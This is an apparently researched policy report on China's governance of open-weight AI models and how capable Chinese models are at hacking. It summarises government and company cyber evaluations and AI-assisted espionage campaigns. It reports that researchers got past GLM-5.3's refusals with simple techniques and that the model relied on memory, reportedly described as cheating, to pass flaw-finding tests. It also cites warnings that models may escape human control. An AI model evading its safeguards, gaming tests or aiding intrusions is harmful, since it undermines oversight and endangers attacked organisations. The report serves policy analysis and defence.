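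Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also called on them to "ensure security and controllability", in Graham Webster's translation. A speech by Xi isn't law, but officials build policy on his wording. TC260 repeated the phrase about security and controllability in the preface to version 3.0 two months later, and MOFCOM used almost the same words in October. An open-source developer could cite Xi's support for open source, but he did not say which goal takes priority when an open model is dangerous.

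The security services entered the discussion in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six risks from AI. He listed rumours and hostile propaganda that threaten political security first and cyberattacks second, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He wrote that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were turning the discovery of software flaws into an industrial process and endangering China's critical infrastructure. Both models are American and closed, so the essay is weak evidence that Chen wants to limit Chinese releases. He might instead want better defences, perhaps with the help of Chinese open models.

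On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The statement itself set no rules, and the life-cycle part wasn't new, since TC260 had asked for protection "throughout the life cycle" of powerful systems in 2024.

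The other was *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in Qiushi creates no legal duty, but it makes strict measures politically safer for officials to propose. Its argument about humans losing control of AI could justify limits on building powerful models as easily as limits on publishing their weights.

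### Proposals for tiered governance

None of these texts specifies which models a developer should not release. Legal scholars have been more specific, generally proposing tiered governance, which means releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models, and keeping the most sensitive ones closed or inside China.

Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented one version in May 2026 at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, summarise his three tiers:

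- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major state grant, proposed a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose published weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

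The two proposals would cover different models. Chen sorts technology largely by its importance to the state, so his top tier could include a model that is useless for hacking but valuable to the army or to Chinese industry. Huang's test depends on the harm a model could do, which makes it much closer to a restriction on cyber-safety grounds, but it is too broad as summarised. Any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, and defenders use models for that purpose. Unless a regulator specifies how many flaws a model must find, how serious they must be and how much human help it can have, the list could cover nearly every strong open model in China.

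Legal scholars had discussed tiered regulation in journals for some time. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model AI law, wrote about governing open-source models in 2024, and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law did so with a co-author in 2025. Cheung and Wang count both among the prominent supporters of tiered regulation. The country's highest court hosted the May roundtable, where the idea was discussed, but did not adopt Chen's scheme.

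By late July the idea had reached a mass audience through Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV commentary account. Its article, which Hong Kong's HK01 reprinted as *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, cites AI industry policy researchers. Under their version, developers could open basic capabilities fully and some frontier capabilities partly, while high-risk capabilities would need access controls and safety tests. Developers would check for dangerous capabilities before release. After release, someone would have to handle newly found vulnerabilities, report serious incidents and govern modified versions.

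But most of the article defends Chinese open models against American critics. It contrasts tiered governance with "indiscriminate" blocking, and argues that governments should judge a model by its abilities and risks rather than its country of origin. Tiered governance is therefore also a reply to proposals in Washington to ban Chinese models, and state media could promote it for that reason even if Beijing had no plans to stop any releases.

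Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance, a stronger claim than the evidence then supported. MOFCOM had already met companies about limits on their best models, but Cheung and Wang acknowledge that only scholars and state media were discussing tiered governance and that it had not entered legislation. The evidence became stronger in October. MOFCOM's draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The draft resembles Chen's middle tier and part of Huang's list. The ministry may have borrowed from the scholars or reached similar answers on its own.

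### How often does guidance become a rule?

Sheehan and Singer compare TC260's framework to the voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster, and the record since 2023 partly supports that expectation.

| Earlier text | What followed | Time taken | Binding? |
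|---|---|---|---|
| Draft chatbot rules, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 | 4 months | Yes |
| TC260's chatbot safety requirements, February 2024 | National standard in effect, November 2025 | 20 months | Formally no, but used for filing |
| Version 1.0's call for labels on AI content, September 2024 | Labelling rules in effect, September 2025 | 12 months | Yes |
| Draft emergency guide, December 2024 | Final guide, September 2025 | 9 months | No |
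| Version 1.0's call to register systems above a capability threshold, September 2024 | No such registration by December 2026 | More than 2 years so far | No |
| Version 2.0's scheme for grading risks, September 2025 | Call for drafters of a standard ten days later; grading principles still in an appendix to version 3.0 | Unfinished | No |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Mandatory safety standard in drafting by September 2026 | Unfinished | It would be |

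Labelling is the framework's clearest success, but it was an easy one because the deep-synthesis rules had already required some labels from January 2023. The chatbot rules show that the CAC can move quickly when it considers a product urgent. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the agency finished those rules, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Beijing has therefore delayed AI releases before, although its main concern then was what chatbots might say.

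Guidance on severe risks has made much less progress. Version 1.0 proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, which is the closest TC260 came in 2024 to a check based on what a model can do. Two years later, filing requirements still depend on a service's audience. TC260 also dropped its warning about malware and weapons when it turned its chatbot requirements into a national standard. The grading scheme has five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project. But it grades risk partly by where and how widely people use a system, which is hard to know before a developer posts the weights.

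AI agents may become the first exception. In the May 2026 policy, the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A mandatory standard would make at least some of this a legal duty. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that such a standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It might still not cover open-weight models, because the person who downloads one and builds an agent from it is often not its developer.

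China's first binding limit on AI hacking tools is more likely to come from its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) than from its AI safety standards. Within five weeks of version 3.0, and without waiting for an agreed test, MOFCOM put malware and vulnerability-discovery tools into a draft export rule, using a catalogue that already has legal force. TC260 would need to agree on a test before turning its new section on hacking into a standard. If it moved as quickly as Chinese agencies did on the labelling rules or the chatbot standard, the new standard would take effect between September 2027 and the middle of 2028.

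## How much can Chinese models help with cyberattacks?

By the autumn of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model could turn software flaws into working attacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. American models had improved again by then, and most estimates put the best open models four to seven months behind. China-linked hackers were also using Chinese models in real break-ins, although people still chose the targets.

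### Claude Mythos Preview

Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent several weeks using it to look for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about. Anthropic reported finding thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld their details. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders later used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

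The best independent evidence from that month is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

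AISI then tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. In later tests it finished six times out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times.

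The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once given access to their networks. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Three kinds of hacking test

The common tests of hacking ability measure quite different skills, but news reports often call a model "as good as Mythos at hacking" based on just one of them.

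| Skill | Example of a test | What the model starts with | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | CyberGym | A program's source code | Trigger an error that confirms a flaw |
| Exploiting a flaw | ExploitBench | One of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes it | Gain as much control as possible, ideally by running code of its own |
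| Completing an attack | The Last Ones | Access to a network with deliberate weak points | Carry out 32 steps in order |

Many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program. To exploit one, an attacker has to turn the crash into control of the computer, usually despite protections the software's developers have added. A complete attack then requires dozens of further actions, and a model that loses track of its plan halfway will fail even if it is good at each part. Finding flaws is also the skill defenders need most, so a high score on it is less alarming than a high score on exploiting flaws or carrying out complete attacks.

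Testers can report ExploitBench results as the share of 16 intermediate capabilities that a model reached or as the number of times it built a full exploit. A model that scores 24% on the first measure might never build a working exploit.

### GLM-5.2 and the claim that it matched Mythos

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. Within days, the software security company Semgrep had tested it, and news outlets were announcing that a free Chinese model had caught up with Mythos. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model on targeted tasks in finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded that the tests by Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, supported a narrow claim that the model can help security analysts, not that it matches Mythos at building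 exploits or finding zero-days by itself.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the other skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the ExploitBench capabilities, against 57% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39% of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, while Mythos Preview solved 66%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and about equal to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. So GLM-5.2 may well have rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws, but it was much worse at exploiting them.

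CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. A model that accepts such tasks will help criminals who leave out their motive, but a developer that trains its model to refuse them all will lose security professionals as customers.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. The American ExploitBench average comes from the assessment's chart, as reported by The Decoder.

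| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench capabilities reached | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The gap was widest for full exploits. Kimi K3 built none for the 41 flaws, while the leading American models built 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April. The best American models completed it six or seven times out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can finish such an attack but not how often it would.

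These results don't contradict the claim about GLM-5.2, because Semgrep tested finding flaws, while the two governments tested exploiting them and completing attacks. Kimi K3 can be both far behind in skill, which its scores measure, and poorly safeguarded, since nothing in the model stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

The scores probably overstate the gap that matters to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Someone without special access would therefore have to choose between a weaker model that complies and a stronger one that often refuses. The evaluation was also preliminary. It used only a few tests, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

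### GLM-5.3

The gap in exploit-building narrowed sharply in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, ahead of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

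Anthropic published the results of its own exploit tests on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built full ExploitBench exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser component and several drivers. A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

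Z.ai sells GLM-5.3, and Anthropic competes with it while calling for more regulation, so both companies had reasons to rate the model highly, but government testers broadly agree with them. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and Japan's AI safety institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

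This evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Mythos Preview was no longer one of the leading American models. It built a full exploit in about 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading American models in the July evaluation of Kimi K3 did so for about half of the flaws. The set-ups may have differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker at complete attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on carrying out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, similar test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries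 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Irregular's results also suggest that a model's memory of the code may inflate its score for finding flaws. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 drew on its memory of the original code. That memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. A model that remembers the original can presumably notice what the testers changed, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory could inflate American scores too.

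GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse in testing. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a rival's model, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

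GLM-5.3 may remain the best Chinese open model for hacking for a while, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed Chinese model could be stronger. In June, the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### How many months behind?

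Researchers estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. In practice, this mostly compares Chinese open models with American closed ones.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
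| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and the CAISI figure comes from the Straits Times report. The Epoch estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised in *The Epoch Brief*.

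AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* helps explain the spread. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The lag therefore depends on the task. In 2025, AISI measured a longer lag of six to ten months.

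A lag of a few months makes a large difference in cyber capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a half to a third as long. But progress is also fast enough that by next summer, anyone may be able to download a model that can do what only the best American models can do today. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

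Because the estimates are based on release dates, they also leave out stronger models that American developers have built but not released.

### Hackers who use Chinese models

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described the largest recorded campaign involving a Chinese model. A China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools, and ran it mostly on DeepSeek's models but also on a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

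CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine of the 200 organisations they attacked. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases where it had only moderate confidence, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains.

The people in Vapor Panda chose the targets, set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In at least one case they also supplied credentials from earlier leaks, and the model might not have got in without them. ARTEX provided the tools and a shared record of what each agent had found. The model planned the steps, issued the commands and tried another route when one failed.

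The techniques were familiar, so the model mainly added speed and breadth. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike thinks this lets one operator attack more targets at once, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Vapor Panda also attacked industries it hadn't attacked before, such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, though new orders may explain that. It had been hacking governments since 2021 without any AI that CrowdStrike knew of.

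Other Chinese models score higher than DeepSeek's on hacking tests. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when Anthropic released it seven months earlier. But V4-Pro is very cheap. AISI estimated that a run using 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which at AISI's rates would cost roughly $17 with V4-Pro and $1,200 with Opus. Officials who track only the highest-scoring models could miss the ones that hackers use.

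Other cases also combine AI with a good deal of human work:

- In July, suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands, in intrusions in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, according to Deepwatch.
- An attacker used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial organisations, according to CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations*. CrowdStrike thinks the culprit was probably an individual in China, not a state-linked group.
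- Microsoft found that another China-linked group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX to get from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours in several cases.
- Chinese-speaking hackers attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America with a different AI tool. They broke in by hand, and the AI then helped them take over administrators' accounts within three to four days, according to the security company Kaspersky.

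The reports on the last three don't show that the attackers used a Chinese model. ARTEX is a Chinese-made hacking tool, but it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Hackers who used DeepSeek may not have downloaded its weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through an API. Google's threat researchers told iTnews that they had seen no evidence of hacking without human involvement.

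CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for. The totals are probably still too low, since the hacker may be the only one who knows that a downloaded model was involved.

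## Why would cyber risk lead Beijing to restrict releases, and what holds it back?

Chinese officials have so far let companies publish even the models that are best at hacking. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, expects this to change. In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (2026), he predicts that hackers will use very capable open models for all sorts of attacks, and that the Communist Party will respond with regulation when some of these attacks make it look bad. Graham Webster also thinks cyber risk could lead to restrictions, but only if it outweighs what China gains from openness.

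The full argument for restriction depends on five claims:

- An open Chinese model will soon let criminals or hostile groups do severe damage that they could not do otherwise.
- The damage will fall partly on Chinese systems or on China's reputation.
- Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
- China can expect to lose more from publishing the weights than it gains.
- Regulators can act in time.

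Nobody seriously disputes that published weights are beyond recall, but the other four claims are open to challenge.

### The older prediction about dissent

People were predicting a clampdown before hacking was a major concern. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention to Chinese AI, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (Yoon) suggested that Beijing's concern with control might lead it to rethink its support for open models. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) described a cycle in which Beijing promotes technology for growth when it feels vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. By that pattern, DeepSeek's success should have led to tighter control, though Singer and Sheehan noted that a weak economy favored loosening.

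Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to clamp down on open models for the most commonly predicted reason, that dissidents would use them to get around state controls and stir up a revolt. Officials already control the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Anyone addressing large numbers of people in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not it used AI. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and the most capable models need expensive hardware. Webster adds that discontent too widespread for the state to repress would threaten the Party with or without AI.

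His point about platforms is the most convincing. Users can retrain a model to remove its political restrictions, and a small model on a laptop can write propaganda. But open models have been able to do this for years, and Beijing has let companies publish better and better ones, which makes the prediction even less likely. Holding back only the newest models would achieve little because the older ones are already public.

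Hacking is different because the newest models are much better at it than last year's. An attacker also doesn't need to reach an audience on a Chinese platform and may live abroad, where Chinese identity checks don't apply.

### Skill and computing power

Webster's main objection to the cyber argument is that a threat depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic's alarming results with Mythos required a skilled security team and enormous computing resources in addition to a new model. A Chinese release would be decisive only for attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better model. Webster is unsure whether such attackers exist.

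An engineer at Z.ai made a similar point to Cheung and Wang in July, saying that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has enough computing power, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models. Hackers' choices that summer supported this. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, which were cheaper and had weaker safeguards.

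But cost does little to stop attackers, as the $20 exploit built with GLM-5.3-Flash showed. They can also rent hardware or buy access from a company that hosts open models, although the host could then monitor their use.

The need for skill is probably a bigger barrier, but it is also falling. iTnews reports that Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August. ARTEX is the hacking program that Vapor Panda ran on DeepSeek's models. One of the researchers called the recent ARTEX attacks a warning shot from "skids", slang for amateurs who rely on other people's tools. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic in September described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-day flaws in a major security product. The group included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If it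 had used a model with downloaded weights instead, it could have done similar work unobserved.

Severe damage has been forecast but not yet seen. Martin notes that reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels by mid-September, but nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks. The forecast is plausible because closed models are improving quickly and open models have been only a few months behind them.

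### Would China be among the victims?

China was vulnerable to capable states long before Mythos. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the case again in August 2026 as evidence that Washington was preparing for large-scale destructive attacks. If Chinese officials believe this, a published Chinese model adds little to the American threat they already face. Webster says China goes from very vulnerable to "vulnerable in a new way".

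This objection applies only to states that are already capable, and Trivium China identifies other dangers. American actors who can't get the best American models could attack China with a Chinese one. Other hackers could use Chinese models against third countries, whose governments might then blame China for irresponsible behaviour. The threat of Chinese retaliation is also less likely to deter a criminal gang than a government.

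China may also be less well prepared than the United States. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing but left China out. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, describes cybersecurity at Chinese state-owned companies as notoriously poor and suggests they might be the first victims of an open model of this kind.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, complained in June that American organisations could use Mythos to look for China's vulnerabilities while China could not even see the model. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he wants a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent and compares it to a nuclear weapon. Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. His argument also supports building such a model but not releasing it, because it would be a poor deterrent if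 every adversary could download it.

Chinese officials do seem worried about cyber risk, though mostly from American models. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that in August officials feared Mythos could be used as a weapon against China and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. They had also discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks from Chinese models. Martin reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about Mythos and criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems" in the same essay. Fear of AI hacking can therefore go together with support for open models.

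The risk to China's reputation is harder to judge. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe involving a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid. But many of the hackers known to use Chinese models work for or with the Chinese state, and their known victims are mostly foreign. TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Beijing routinely denies hacking anyone, and it has kept allowing releases despite reports of such attacks. Uren's prediction probably depends on a different kind of incident, such as criminals using a Chinese model to shut down hospitals in a friendly country.

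### Can Beijing wait and see?

Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Chinese officials could then watch what happens in the United States and block or modify the next domestic release. China would give up little this way, because it would restrict only models whose dangers someone else had already demonstrated.

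American experience may be a poor guide to the dangers of open weights, because the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. There they can ban attackers, as Axios notes of ChatGPT. If a very capable model causes more harm when its weights are open and nobody can supervise its users, the first evidence will probably come from a Chinese model.

A few months is also a short time for making rules. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, and the commerce ministry proposed its export controls two months after that. Officials can stop a release informally much faster, but they first have to recognise the danger. A ChinaTalk writer points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the leadership on AI also has a stake in the AI race.

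The case of ARTEX suggests that restricting code after its release would achieve little. Its developer withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, according to iTnews, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

Officials who conclude that a model is dangerous could also choose a milder measure than a ban, such as requiring developers to filter the training data or train the model to refuse more requests. Webster thinks officials might consider these measures good enough for China, even if foreign experts disagree. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who calls removing material on cyberattacks "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but says that no current method can eliminate the risk.

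Beijing could take milder measures than banning open weights, which is a good reason to doubt that it will ban them. But a rule requiring such measures would still restrict releases, and it would fit Uren's prediction that regulators will "rein in" very capable models.

### What China gains from open weights

Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Chinese companies probably adopted openness on their own to catch up with American competitors, and the government took it up after it was already working, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*. The clearest benefit is foreign adoption. Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead, according to Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*. Other measures point the same way:

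- Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to spring 2026, more than those of any other country, according to Hugging Face (2026).
- By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*.
- In the first half of 2026, scientists used Qwen in 22.0% of papers that relied on a single family of language models and in 62.1% of papers that used several, according to Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*.

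These figures overstate China's influence abroad, because many of the users are Chinese. Among papers that used only one family of models, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models. They think companies may be reluctant to disclose that they use these models, since researchers at American companies do work with them.

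Foreign customers like Chinese models mainly because they are nearly as good as the best American ones and much cheaper, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Companies can also run open models on their own hardware without sending sensitive data elsewhere, as Lawfare notes. That option is especially important for Chinese developers because many foreigners distrust their servers. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API". In July 2026 Microsoft was reportedly considering hosting a DeepSeek model in the United States, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

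Open models also bring diplomatic goodwill. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries adopting Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them.

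Open release also helps China cope with a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A company that sells access through an API needs enough chips to serve all its customers, but users who download the weights supply their own. Outside developers also improve the models for free.

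Jin and colleagues found that after major US policy moves such as chip controls, copying of language-model projects on GitHub rose about 12 times as much for projects linked to China as for those linked to the United States. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with chip controls making open models more attractive.

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights also serve Beijing's idea of national security, which includes technological independence. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published models, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Government agencies, banks and the army can run the models offline and train them on classified data, without depending on a company that might cut them off.

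Not all of these benefits require publication, however. Suppose companies shared the weights of their best models only with approved users inside China:

| Benefit | What would happen to it? |
|---|---|
| Foreign adoption | China would lose some of it, especially among customers who won't use a Chinese API |
| Goodwill abroad | It would probably suffer, though older open models would remain available |
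| Foreign users' computing power and improvements | China would lose these for the newest models |
| Help for Chinese chipmakers | Mostly unaffected, since developers could give them the weights privately |
| Offline use by the government and army | Mostly unaffected, for the same reason |

The choice therefore depends mainly on what China gains abroad. China would lose much less by restricting only its best models than by closing them all, because many foreign customers use Chinese models for work that doesn't need the best ones. But if rivals kept improving their open models, China's lead would shrink within a year or two.

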